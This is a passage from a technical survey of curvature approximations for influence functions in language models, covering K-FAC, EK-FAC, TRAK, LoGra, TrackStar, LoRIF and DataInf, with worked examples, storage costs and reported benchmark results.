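Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and two training examples. The first has activation (2, 0) and output gradient (1, 0), so its stacked gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0). The second has activation (0, 1) and output gradient (0, 2), so its stacked gradient is (0, 0, 0, 2). Averaging the outer products of these two vectors gives the true block, diag(2, 0, 0, 2).

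K-FAC averages the activations and output gradients separately. The activation matrix is X = diag(2, 0.5), and the output-gradient matrix is Y = diag(0.5, 2). Their Kronecker product is diag(1, 4, 0.25, 1).

| Weight | True curvature | K-FAC | Correct weight in the inverse, with damping of 0.01 | K-FAC's weight in the inverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.990 |
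| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 4 | 100 | 0.249 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 3.85 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.498 | 0.990 |

K-FAC's largest error is in the second row. Input 1 is large on one example and output 2 has a large gradient on the other, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 4 for the weight between them. The true curvature is zero because the large input and the large gradient never occur on the same example.

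K-FAC roughly doubles the scores of the two training examples and leaves their order unchanged, because neither gradient has a component along the middle two weights. The error matters for a new example with activation (1, 0) and output gradient (0, 1). Its gradient lies entirely along the second weight, where K-FAC's inverse is about 400 times too small. This could happen when an analyst estimates the curvature from a sample of the data and scores examples outside it.

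### EK-FAC

The eigenvectors of X ⊗ Y are the Kronecker products of the eigenvectors of X and Y, and its eigenvalues are the products of theirs. For the layer with 45 million weights, K-FAC thus derives 45 million eigenvalues from only 15,104 numbers. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, observed that one can afford to estimate and store every eigenvalue separately. Their method, EK-FAC, works as follows for influence scores:

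1. Run the model on a sample of the training data, draw labels from its predictions, and compute X and Y for each layer.
2. Find the eigenvectors of X and Y, and put them in the columns of two matrices, B and E.
3. Go through data again. Rotate each layer gradient dhᵀ into the new basis by computing Eᵀ(dhᵀ)B, square every entry, and average the squares. This gives a table of corrected eigenvalues, one for each weight in the layer.
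4. For each query, rotate the query gradient V in the same way to get EᵀVB. Divide each entry by the corresponding corrected eigenvalue plus the damping λ, then rotate back by multiplying by E on the left and Bᵀ on the right.

In the four-weight example, X and Y are diagonal, so their eigenvectors are the coordinate axes and the rotation changes nothing. The average squared gradients are 2, 0, 0 and 2, and EK-FAC reproduces the true block exactly.

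The decomposition also simplifies damping. Adding λI to X ⊗ Y generally gives a matrix that is not a Kronecker product, so it can't be inverted by inverting the two factors separately. Adding constants to X and Y instead, as in the optimiser of Martens and Grosse, keeps the Kronecker form but changes the matrix in other ways. Once the eigenvalues are known, damping only requires adding λ to each one.

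George and colleagues prove that, for the chosen eigenvectors, the corrected eigenvalues minimise the sum of squared errors over all entries of the block. Rotating into the eigenvector basis leaves this sum unchanged, so the best diagonal matrix in that basis has the same diagonal as the true block. The entries of that diagonal are the average squared gradients in the rotated basis. K-FAC uses the same eigenvectors with its own eigenvalues, so EK-FAC is never further from the true block than K-FAC by this measure.

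The theorem does not guarantee better influence scores, because these depend on the matrix's inverse. George and colleagues note in a footnote that a closer approximation to the matrix need not give a closer inverse-vector product. However, Hong and colleagues find that K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of its error in influence scores, so correcting them is worthwhile in practice.

George and colleagues also compared eigenvalues in one layer of an image-compressing network small enough for them to compute the true values. During training, K-FAC's eigenvalues soon drifted away from the true ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer. Part of EK-FAC's advantage came from fresher estimates, because the researchers computed the eigenvectors only once, at the start, but kept updating EK-FAC's eigenvalues. That part disappears in attribution, where the parameters are fixed.

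EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors and corrects only the scale along each one. If the true block has eigenvectors that are not Kronecker products of smaller vectors, it has nonzero off-diagonal entries in K-FAC's eigenbasis. EK-FAC ignores these entries, and this problem is hard to avoid in transformers.

### One weight matrix, many tokens

A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so the gradient for a sequence is a sum of outer products, one per position, and K-FAC's starting formula no longer holds. Convolutional networks have the same problem because they apply one set of weights to every patch of an image.

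Suppose the two examples above are two tokens of a single sequence. Their gradients add up to (2, 0, 0, 2), and the true block becomes

[4, 0, 0, 4; 0, 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0; 4, 0, 0, 4].

EK-FAC keeps the diagonal, diag(4, 0, 0, 4), and drops the two off-diagonal 4s. The true curvature is 8 along (1, 0, 0, 1), where the two active weights rise together, and zero along (1, 0, 0, −1), where one rises and the other falls. EK-FAC assigns 4 to both directions. With damping of 1, the correct inverse multiplies the first direction by 1/9 and the second by 1, while EK-FAC multiplies both by 1/5.

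This example also illustrates the footnote about inverse products. The matrix diag(8, 0, 0, 8) is further from the true block than EK-FAC's matrix, but it gives the exact inverse product for a query gradient of (1, 0, 0, 1).

The corner entries would average to zero over many samples if the signs of the two output gradients varied independently. In a transformer, the signs are generally not independent, because attention links the positions.

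*Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to adapt K-FAC to shared weights. *K-FAC-expand* treats each position as a separate example and drops all cross terms between positions. *K-FAC-reduce* averages the activations over the sequence, sums the output gradients, and takes the Kronecker product of the results. In the two-token example, the average activation is (1, 0.5) and the summed output gradient is (1, 2), so K-FAC-reduce replaces the true gradient (2, 0, 0, 2) with (1, 2, 0.5, 1). This keeps some of the interaction between the tokens but gives nonzero gradients to two weights whose true gradients are zero.

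K-FAC-expand suits models with a separate loss term at every position, such as language models, while K-FAC-reduce suits models that combine the positions into a single prediction, such as image classifiers. Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that, in its own setting, each version gives the exact within-layer blocks for a deep linear network trained with a Gaussian model of the errors. The proof for K-FAC-expand fails even for very simple transformers because attention mixes the positions.

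On a small version of GPT-2, K-FAC-reduce also took 70% as long to compute as K-FAC-expand. When Eschenhagen and colleagues trained a graph network and a vision transformer with each version, they found little difference in the number of steps needed. They did not compute influence scores, so whether the choice between them matters for attribution remains open.

Grosse and colleagues in effect use K-FAC-expand for the eigenvectors but estimate the eigenvalues from gradients summed over the whole sequence. In the two-token example, this gives the correct diagonal of 4, 0, 0 and 4, whereas K-FAC-expand alone would give nonzero curvature to all four weights. The compromise gets the scale right along each chosen direction but drops the off-diagonal entries, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge could be significant.

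### Storage for one layer

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, a size found in 7-billion-parameter language models, the savings are enormous:

| Stored item | Entries | Size at four bytes per entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The layer's weights | 45 million | 180 megabytes |
| Full curvature block | 2 × 10^15 | 8 petabytes |
| Two Kronecker factors, or their eigenvectors | 138 million | 550 megabytes |
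| Corrected eigenvalues | 45 million | 180 megabytes |

EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors and the corrected eigenvalues, 183 million numbers in all, or about four times as many as the layer has weights. For M inputs and P outputs, the ratio is

M/P + P/M + 1.

The ratio of curvature storage to layer size is smallest for a square layer, at 3, and rises as the layer's input and output sizes grow further apart. A layer that turns 4,096 activations into scores for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need almost nine times the storage of its own weights.

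Factoring also reduces the number of operations. Decomposing the two factors takes on the order of M³ + P³ operations, about 1.4 × 10^12 for this layer, compared with 9 × 10^22 for the full block. Multiplying a query gradient by K-FAC's inverse takes M²P + MP² multiplications, as many as running 15,104 tokens forward through the layer. EK-FAC takes about twice that because it rotates the gradient into the new basis and back.

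These savings do not depend on how much data goes into the estimate. The Kronecker form also avoids the rank limit of the gradient covariance that Yao and colleagues computed from 32 examples. If 32 activation vectors and 32 output gradients give factors of rank 32 each, their Kronecker product has rank 32 × 32 = 1,024. With 11,008 tokens, both factors of the large layer can have full rank, in which case K-FAC assigns positive curvature to all 45 million directions.

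Some of that curvature comes from the independence assumption, not the data. In the four-weight example, two gradients produced four positive eigenvalues, two of which should have been zero. A full-rank estimate is easier to invert, but its rank alone is not evidence that it is accurate.

### Layers left out

Grosse and colleagues compute influence only for a transformer's *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. They treat the attention layers, the token embeddings and the normalisation parameters as fixed. They defend this choice by arguing that the MLP layers hold most of the parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there, but they concede that it probably misses some patterns of influence.

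*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measures the loss on a tiny language model with 1.18 million MLP parameters and 0.39 million attention parameters:

| Layers included | Accuracy score | Time to fit EK-FAC | Time to compute scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP and attention | 0.612 | 1.168 hours | 3.574 seconds |
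| MLP only | 0.523 | 1.141 hours | 2.645 seconds |

The paper concludes that leaving out attention does no substantial damage, since attention accounts for a quarter of the parameters but only 14.5% of the influence. That percentage matches the relative drop in the accuracy score, from 0.612 to 0.523, which is not negligible. The time savings in this test were also modest, at 2% for fitting and 26% for computing the scores. In a large model, saving memory might be a better reason to omit attention, but a test on a tiny model cannot show how much accuracy would be lost.

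### The 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, then became the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions, applying it to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

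They set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's average corrected eigenvalue. If a few very large eigenvalues dominate the average, as measured spectra suggest, this damping probably exceeds the curvature in most directions, so the score weights those directions about equally.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, even the Kronecker factors took too much memory. Grosse and colleagues split the inputs and outputs of each layer into two groups and ignored the entries between groups, which halved the storage. They tested this shortcut on the 810-million-parameter model with five queries, and the scores still correlated closely with those from ordinary EK-FAC.

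Grosse and colleagues used the gradient of each candidate training sequence for many queries. To hold hundreds of queries in memory at once, they multiplied each query gradient by the inverse curvature matrix, then compressed the result for each layer to a matrix of rank 32. For a layer of 4,096 by 11,008, the compressed gradient takes 483,000 numbers instead of 45 million. The compression introduced negligible error into the scores.

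The block-diagonal form also let them divide each score among the layers. On average, influence was spread about evenly through the network. The middle layers tended to pick out training text thematically related to the query, while the top and bottom layers picked out text with similar wording. This division is exact for EK-FAC's score, but only because the method ignores the curvature between layers.

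#### The check against an iterative solver

Grosse and colleagues used the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as ground truth instead of retraining. A damped Gauss-Newton score approximates the PBRF.

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC with the iterative solver LiSSA and the gradient dot product. The small-scale tests used two regression datasets and three image datasets, with 500 random training examples and ten test examples each. The networks were perceptrons with two hidden layers, except for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They then repeated the comparison on the 810-million-parameter language model with five queries, using many optimisation steps to approximate the PBRF.

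In every test, EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated with the PBRF about equally well, and both did better than the dot product. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster over ten queries, even counting the time to fit it, because LiSSA had to solve each query from scratch.

The comparison supports using curvature and shows that EK-FAC is an efficient way to do so, but it is weaker evidence that EK-FAC's assumptions do little harm. Given enough steps and a suitable step size, LiSSA converges to the product that EK-FAC only approximates, so equal accuracy could mean that EK-FAC's errors were unimportant or that LiSSA had not converged. In the later ASTRA experiments by Wang and colleagues, a better solver with the same damping usually predicted the results of retraining more accurately than EK-FAC, which makes the second explanation plausible.

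Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF as ground truth, but they say they did not test how well it describes real training. They also did not check the 52-billion-parameter model against the PBRF.

They also compared the top results of EK-FAC and the dot product in a search of 100,000 training sequences. One query was a prompt for the 810-million-parameter model to complete a sentence about how economists measure inflation. Of the 50 sequences that EK-FAC scored highest, 36 contained a keyword from the query or its answer, compared with 10 of the dot product's top 50. The dot product's top result was a description of vehicle damage records. EK-FAC's results look more sensible, but shared words do not prove that a sequence influenced the model.

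### Later uses

*Usable XAI* (2024) later applied EK-FAC to four other language models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. It gave a fine-tuned model the first three sentences of a training sample, had the model write a continuation, and checked whether that sample ranked among the most influential. This tests whether the score can find a related text, as a good search engine might, but not whether removing that text from the training data would change the output.

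Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended K-FAC and EK-FAC to diffusion models. Their method outperformed earlier attribution methods on the linear datamodeling score and in retraining tests that left out the most influential images. These results are stronger evidence than agreement with the PBRF, because the ground truth comes from retraining.

EK-FAC was still in regular use in 2026, including in the studies by Yao and colleagues and by Kreer and colleagues described earlier. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) computes all its influence scores with EK-FAC, using the Kronfluence software package. Like the 2023 study, it fits separate blocks for MLP layers.

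Another software package, Bergson, offers K-FAC, EK-FAC, a variant called TKFAC, and Shampoo, a related method from optimisation. Its documentation, *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, also lists as options the gradient covariance, under the name "gradient autocorrelation", and statistics saved by the training optimiser.

K-FAC has several versions. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) relates each version to the curvature matrix it approximates, so that programmers can test their code.

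Evidence on how well influence functions work for pretraining has also lagged behind their use. In November 2026, more than three years after the 52-billion-parameter study, Sindlinger and colleagues described their work as the first systematic evaluation for language-model pretraining. They separated the training texts with a chosen property from the rest of the corpus, so they knew in advance which texts a good influence score should identify.

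## Gradient covariance in a compressed space

K-FAC and EK-FAC keep gradients at full length and simplify the matrix. The main alternative shortens the gradients instead. It multiplies every gradient by a fixed matrix P with relatively few rows, an operation called *projection*, and then computes and inverts an ordinary gradient covariance in the small space. With C for the gradient covariance and λ for the damping, the score is

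(Pq)ᵀ (PCPᵀ + λI)⁻¹ (Pg).

A gradient compressed to 4,096 numbers takes 16 kilobytes, so an analyst can store one for every training example and compare each new query with the stored set. Full gradients are too large to store this way, so EK-FAC usually requires recomputing them for every batch of queries.

### What projection preserves

Most methods fill P with random numbers. If P has k rows of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/k, the dot product of two projected gradients equals the original dot product on average. For two nearly perpendicular gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√k, which is 0.016 for k = 4,096 and 0.004 for k = 65,536. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) gives a similar guarantee for all pairs in a fixed set of vectors at once, and the required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

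This error depends on the lengths of the gradients but not on the number of parameters. Projection noise can therefore hide a weak similarity between two long gradients. This is a concern because the gradients Yao and colleagues measured were almost perpendicular.

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out that preserving dot products does not guarantee preserving the effect of the inverse matrix, which an influence score also needs. Suppose the Hessian is again diag(100, 1), the query gradient is (1, 1), and the training gradients are A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 2). Let P add the two entries of a vector, so the query becomes 2, A becomes 10 and B becomes 2. The dot products with the query are now 20 for A and 4 for B, both exactly twice their original values, so their ratio is unchanged. But the Hessian becomes the single number 101, which gives compressed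 scores of 0.198 for A and 0.040 for B. A therefore ranks first by a factor of five, just as it does without any curvature, whereas the correct scores are 0.1 for A and 2 for B, which put B first.

Random projection can lose a large model's curvature information in the same way. Each row of a random P mixes all the principal directions. If the curvature is spread fairly evenly over many more than k of them, PCPᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, and the score is again a gradient dot product. But if C has only r nonzero eigenvalues and both gradients lie in the span of their eigenvectors, a random projection to at least r dimensions preserves the undamped score exactly.

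Damping makes the requirement easier to meet, because directions with curvature far below λ hardly affect the inverse. The *effective dimension*, the sum of σ/(σ + λ) over all eigenvalues σ, is roughly the number of directions that still do. For the Llama-1 model that Klochkov and Liu measured, it is at most 8,000 with damping of 5 and at most 800,000 with damping of 0.05. A compressed space large enough for heavy damping may therefore be far too small for light damping.

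### TRAK: one dense projection

Park and colleagues start from logistic regression, for which a standard formula predicts the effect of removing an example. They replace the network's output with its first-order approximation around the trained parameters. The result is a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of the log-odds, one per parameter. They then project those features down to k dimensions with a single dense Gaussian matrix.

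Write φᵢ for the compressed log-odds gradient of training example i, φ for that of the query, and Φ for the table with one row φᵢ per training example. TRAK's score is

φᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct label. The last factor converts the log-odds gradient back to the length of the loss gradient. For each model, TRAK stores Φ, the probabilities and a k-by-k matrix.

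Park and colleagues average these quantities over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to smooth out differences between training runs. They then shrink all the scores towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest to zero. An earlier method, *datamodels*, fits scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. On image classifiers and a BERT language model, TRAK reached about the same LDS as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Much of TRAK's accuracy depends on training several models, which someone with only one large language model cannot do.

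The dense matrix is also a problem at that scale because it has a column for every parameter. Choe and colleagues ran out of memory on 80-gigabyte GPUs when they tried TRAK on models with over a billion parameters. Generating the random entries as needed avoids storing them, but the multiplication usually still takes more computation than the backward pass that produced the gradient.

### LoGra: projecting activations and output gradients

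LoGra, the method of Choe and colleagues, exploits the structure that K-FAC also uses. A linear layer's gradient on a sequence is a sum over tokens of h ⊗ d, where h is the activation and d the output gradient. If the projection is itself a Kronecker product, P₁ ⊗ P₂, then

(P₁ ⊗ P₂) Σ (h ⊗ d) = Σ (P₁h ⊗ P₂d).

Software can therefore compress h and d separately and multiply the short vectors together, without ever building the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, compressing each side to 64 numbers gives a projected gradient of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The memory for the projection matrices falls accordingly:

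| Projection | Shape | Entries | Size at four bytes per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 4,096 × 45 million | 1.8 × 10^11 | 740 gigabytes |
| LoGra | 64 × 4,096 and 64 × 11,008 | 970,000 | 3.9 megabytes |

For a whole model with 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues give totals of 128 terabytes and about 1 gigabyte. They implement the projection by adding a small three-part module to each layer. Its outer parts hold P₁ and P₂, and its middle part starts at zero so that the model's outputs do not change. The ordinary gradient of the middle part is the projected gradient.

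The saving makes the projection noisier. Two 64-row projections estimate the squared length of a single token's gradient with a typical error of 25%, compared with 2% for a dense projection to 4,096 numbers. The error is smaller for gradients that sum over many dissimilar tokens.

LoGra stores the compressed gradients and inverts one covariance matrix per layer, with 4,096 rows in this example. Choe and colleagues justify discarding directions by comparing projection to damping. If the training gradients' average squared component along a direction equals that direction's curvature σ, its typical contribution to the score is proportional to σ/(σ + λ). Damping therefore shrinks a direction's contribution gradually as its curvature falls, while projection could remove low-curvature directions entirely.

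But a random projection does not do that, because it mixes sharp and flat directions. The argument better supports a version of LoGra that fills P₁ and P₂ with the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's two factors. This version beat random projection on two image datasets but did worse on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect the GPT-2 result was due to their K-FAC implementation, which ignored that a transformer applies the same weights at every token. Another possible reason is that flat directions carry useful signal, as Wang and colleagues found on small image networks.

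In retraining tests on the same three tasks, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than the gradient dot product.

### TrackStar: three corrections

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced TrackStar, which uses the same two-sided projection. Each gradient g becomes

R^(−1/2) P (g/√V),

rescaled to length 1, and the score is the dot product of two such vectors. Applying the inverse square root of R to both the query and the training gradient has the same effect as applying R⁻¹ once. Chang and colleagues compress the gradients of their 8-billion-parameter model to 65,536 numbers, in 16 blocks of 4,096. R has one matrix per block, with 270 million entries in total instead of 4.3 billion.

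V holds an average squared gradient for each parameter, which the optimiser has already estimated during training. Dividing by √V keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the projection. Without projection, damping or the mixing described below, the division would not change the curvature-corrected dot product. The covariance of the divided gradients is V^(−1/2)CV^(−1/2), with V written as a diagonal matrix, and its inverse multiplies by √V on both sides, which cancels the division. The order of operations therefore matters, and TrackStar divides before the projection mixes the parameters.

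R is a blend of two covariances:

R = αR_query + (1 − α)R_train.

The queries were factual prompts built from templates, such as "is located in the following country". With R_train alone, many of the top results merely resembled the template. Components that all the queries share are large in R_query, so the inverse of the blend suppresses them. R_query alone would exaggerate components that are rare among the queries, and might not be invertible. Chang and colleagues choose α so that the thousandth-largest singular values of the two terms are about equal, which gave α = 0.90 in one experiment and 0.99 in another. The blend helps with search, but it differs from the influence formula, whose matrix depends only on the training data.

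Rescaling each gradient to length 1 keeps long or unusual training texts, which have large gradients, from appearing at the top of every list. It also discards information, since in the influence formula an example with a gradient twice as large has twice the effect.

Chang and colleagues tested these corrections on 5,415 factual queries, searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Their *tail-patch* score is the rise in the correct answer's probability after one extra training step on a retrieved sentence, averaged over the top ten. They also recorded the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top result always states the fact.

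| Division by √V | Covariance | Length 1 | Tail-patch | Mean reciprocal rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | None | No | +0.35% | 0.064 |
| No | None | Yes | +0.65% | 0.266 |
| No | Training | Yes | +0.85% | 0.290 |
| Yes | None | Yes | +0.71% | 0.300 |
| Yes | Training | Yes | +0.87% | 0.295 |
| Yes | Blended | Yes | +0.90% | 0.365 |

Once the training covariance is used, dividing by √V adds almost nothing. In a second test, over the whole pretraining corpus of 365 million texts, all the scores included this division. The plain dot product gave +0.04%, rescaling raised this to +1.95%, and the blended covariance raised it to +2.11%. Most of TrackStar's advantage in this test therefore came from rescaling rather than curvature.

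A tail-patch score measures the effect of one more training step rather than of retraining, so in theory a simple dot product should do best on it. Chang and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that the corrections help, and conclude that they remove noise.

In the Wikipedia test, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 candidate sentences per query to 0.001 with all 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues attribute its poor performance mainly to the lack of rescaling and to the factor 1 − p, which TRAK applies once per text instead of once per token.

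"TrackStar" does not always mean the full method. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, leave out the division by √V in their evaluation.

### LoRIF: larger projections from low-rank pieces

The 8-billion-parameter model's results were still improving at 65,536 numbers per gradient, where Chang and colleagues stopped for lack of memory. Increasing the projected size D further is difficult because the stored gradients grow in proportion to D and the covariance matrix grows with D².

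The larger linear layers of the smallest GPT-2 have 768 units on one side and 3,072 on the other. Compressing each side only fourfold leaves 192 × 768 = 147,456 numbers per gradient. A dense covariance matrix for one such layer has 21.7 billion entries and takes 87 gigabytes, more than many GPUs hold, and inverting it requires additional memory. Li and colleagues designed LoRIF to reduce both the storage for each gradient and the memory for the covariance matrix.

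A low-rank approximation shrinks the stored gradients. Each gradient is treated as a matrix, here 192 by 768, and approximated by a product uvᵀ, where u and v have c columns each. With c = 1, storing u and v takes 192 + 768 = 960 numbers instead of 147,456. In GPT-2's MLP layers, a rank-1 approximation captures only 30% of the squared length of a projected gradient, and a rank-4 approximation only 49%.

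A truncated *singular value decomposition* of the training gradients avoids forming the dense covariance. The N gradients are stacked as the rows of a table with D columns. The decomposition finds the r perpendicular directions v₁, …, vᵣ along which the rows have the largest total squared length, and the singular values s₁, …, sᵣ, which are the square roots of those totals. The covariance, without its factor 1/N, is then approximately VS²Vᵀ, where V has the directions as columns and S is the diagonal matrix of singular values.

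The *Woodbury identity* inverts such a matrix, plus damping, without building it:

(VS²Vᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) I − (1/λ²) V (S⁻² + I/λ)⁻¹ Vᵀ.

The only inverse on the right is of an r-by-r diagonal matrix. Written out direction by direction, this is the same formula as in the earlier example with 32 gradients. The score becomes

(1/λ) qᵀg − Σᵢ [sᵢ²/(λ(sᵢ² + λ))] (vᵢᵀq)(vᵢᵀg),

which is a dot product minus a correction along r directions. With r = 4,096, V takes 2.4 gigabytes for the layer above instead of 87.

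Directions outside the first r keep the weight 1/λ, as if they had no curvature. Li and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the missing correction is small where sᵢ² is far below λ, and training gradients have little length along those directions. Their damping also helps, because they set λ to a tenth of the average of the r largest eigenvalues, which is higher than a tenth of the average of all the eigenvalues.

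They measured the LDS on GPT-2 by training 500 models on random halves of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. "Projected size" in this table refers to the larger layers:

| Method | Projected size D | Rank of stored gradients, c | Curvature rank, r | LDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient dot product | 36,864 | Full | 0 | 0.058 |
| LoGra | 2,304 | Full | Full | 0.137 |
| LoGra | 9,216 | Full | Full | 0.214 |
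| LoGra | 36,864 | Full | Full | 0.312 |
| LoRIF without factored gradients | 147,456 | Full | 4,096 | 0.353 |
| LoRIF without factored gradients | 147,456 | Full | 16,384 | 0.388 |
| LoRIF | 147,456 | 1 | 4,096 | 0.207 |
| LoRIF | 147,456 | 16 | 16,384 | 0.306 |
| LoRIF | 147,456 | 32 | 16,384 | 0.343 |

With a curvature rank of zero, only the dot product remains. Using the full covariance at the same projected size raised the LDS from 0.058 to 0.312, so curvature mattered far more here than in the tail-patch tests. A curvature rank of 4,096, less than 3% of the directions in the larger layers, was enough for an LDS of 0.353. Factoring the gradients lowered the LDS more, with a drop of about 40% when c was cut to 1 at the same rank. EK-FAC, which uses no projection, scored 0.394.

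For a fixed amount of storage, Li and colleagues recommend a larger D over a larger c. Quadrupling D only doubles the size of the factored gradients, while quadrupling c quadruples it. The larger D also improved the LDS more.

They also tested single removals by training GPT-2 on 1,024 sequences with and without each of 50 examples, using 50 random seeds. Averaged over the seeds, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. These correlations are far higher than those from earlier leave-one-out tests of neural networks, probably because of the averaging and because paired runs shared initial parameters and data order.

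The largest test used Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples. Retraining was not feasible, so Li and colleagues used a tail-patch score. LoGra scored 0.177%. LoRIF scored 0.262% with a projection four times larger and 0.391% with one 64 times larger. Both LoRIF configurations used less disk space than LoGra.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from curvature. In the larger configuration, LoRIF corrected only 512 of up to 86,016 directions per layer, and Li and colleagues report no dot-product result at that size. The extra dimensions may have helped mainly by making the dot product less noisy.

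### Diagonal matrices from the optimiser

An approximation that needs much less compute and memory keeps only the diagonal of the covariance, which is one average squared gradient per parameter. *Adam*, a standard optimiser for language models, maintains a running estimate of these averages and divides its steps by their square roots. Anyone who saved the optimiser's state can reuse it without another pass over the data. Bergson can optionally use the saved state of Adam or Adafactor, a related optimiser.

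Adam's estimate only approximates the diagonal of C, because Adam squares the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient, and its average includes gradients from earlier parameter values. A diagonal ignores all correlations between parameters. For example, the Gauss-Newton matrix of the two-weight network is [1, 1; 1, 1]. Its diagonal is (1, 1), so inverting only the diagonal gives the plain gradient dot product.

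Some methods instead use the optimiser's state to predict the next training step. An Adam step divides the example's gradient by √V, whereas inverting the diagonal divides it by V. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library for attribution, provides the full Adam step, which also blends each example's gradient with the optimiser's stored momentum.

Matching the scores to the training optimiser is not always best, even for this purpose. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) used such scores to choose training data at every step for models with 124 million and 720 million parameters. Scores based on AdamW, a variant of Adam, worked best even when the models were trained with a different optimiser, Muon.

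### DataInf: averaging the inverses

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid inverting a large matrix by changing the order of two operations. The damped covariance is an average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI over the n training examples. DataInf inverts each of these first and averages the results:

(average of gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ average of (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Each inverse on the right has a simple form, a special case of the Woodbury identity called the Sherman–Morrison formula. Multiplying out gives the score for each layer:

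(1/λ) [qᵀg − average of (qᵀgᵢ)(gᵢᵀg)/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)].

This needs only dot products between gradients, and no iterative solver or stored matrix.

Swapping the order of averaging and inversion can introduce a large error. Suppose a layer has one parameter, λ is 0.01, and two examples have squared gradients of 0 and 2. The correct inverse is 1/1.01, or about 0.99, but the average of the two inverses is about 50. The two results agree if every example has the same gradient, apart from its sign. They also nearly agree if λ is much larger than every squared gradient length, but then both are close to I/λ and the curvature has little effect.

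Kwon and colleagues prove that the error grows at most with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, provided the gradients and damping are bounded. They therefore recommend DataInf for models fine-tuned with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each layer. On a RoBERTa language model with LoRA matrices of rank 1, 2 and 4, DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact damped formula's scores than those from ten steps of LiSSA or the dot product did. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose, which is consistent with the bound.

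That test used the exact inverse of the gradient covariance, rather than retraining, as its standard. A small calculation also suggests caution in applying DataInf to larger layers. Kwon and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average squared gradient per parameter. In a layer with 10,000 parameters and gradients of equal length, suppose one principal direction holds 1% of their squared length. The exact inverse reduces the weight of that direction about a thousandfold, relative to 1/λ. DataInf reduces it by only 1%, so the score stays close to a dot product.

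### Lost directions and lost correlations

Unlike projection, which loses directions of parameter space, K-FAC keeps them all but loses correlations. In the earlier example of one sequence with two tokens, EK-FAC assigns the same curvature to a sharp direction and a flat one. A gradient covariance can assign them different curvatures, but only if the projection keeps the two directions distinct.

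The two approaches usually also differ in whether they use sampled or actual labels, so a difference in accuracy between them cannot be attributed only to how they treat directions and correlations.

Some software now combines them. Compressing the activations and output gradients separately also compresses K-FAC's two factors separately:

(P₁ ⊗ P₂)(X ⊗ Y)(P₁ ⊗ P₂)ᵀ = (P₁XP₁ᵀ) ⊗ (P₂YP₂ᵀ).

Liu and colleagues apply K-FAC and EK-FAC to compressed gradients from Qwen language models, with 64 numbers on each side. Combining compression with these factored approximations loses both directions and correlations. At 64 by 64, factoring also saves little memory, because the full covariance of a layer's compressed gradient takes only 67 megabytes. It saves more for large projections. In the GPT-2 layer where a dense covariance takes 87 gigabytes, the two compressed factors would take 2.5 megabytes.

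## What estimation and storage cost for a language model

An analyst who uses curvature needs compute and storage to estimate the matrix from training text, decompose or invert it, store the result, and score the training examples. The analyst estimates and decomposes the matrix once per trained model, but repeats the scoring for every batch of queries. The scoring time depends on what the analyst has stored.

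| Cost | EK-FAC on full-length gradients | Covariance of projected gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating | Two passes over a sample of the text | No pass beyond the one that produces the stored gradients |
| Decomposing | Once, at a cost set by the layer widths | Once, at a cost set by the projected size |
| Storing | A fixed amount, however many examples there are | One short gradient per training example |
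| Scoring | A new gradient for every candidate, for every batch of queries | A read of every stored gradient, for every batch of queries |

K-FAC needs only one pass, because it skips the eigenvalue correction. The gradient dot product needs no estimation or decomposition. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA also avoid this up-front computation, but they must run again for every query.

### A budget for one model

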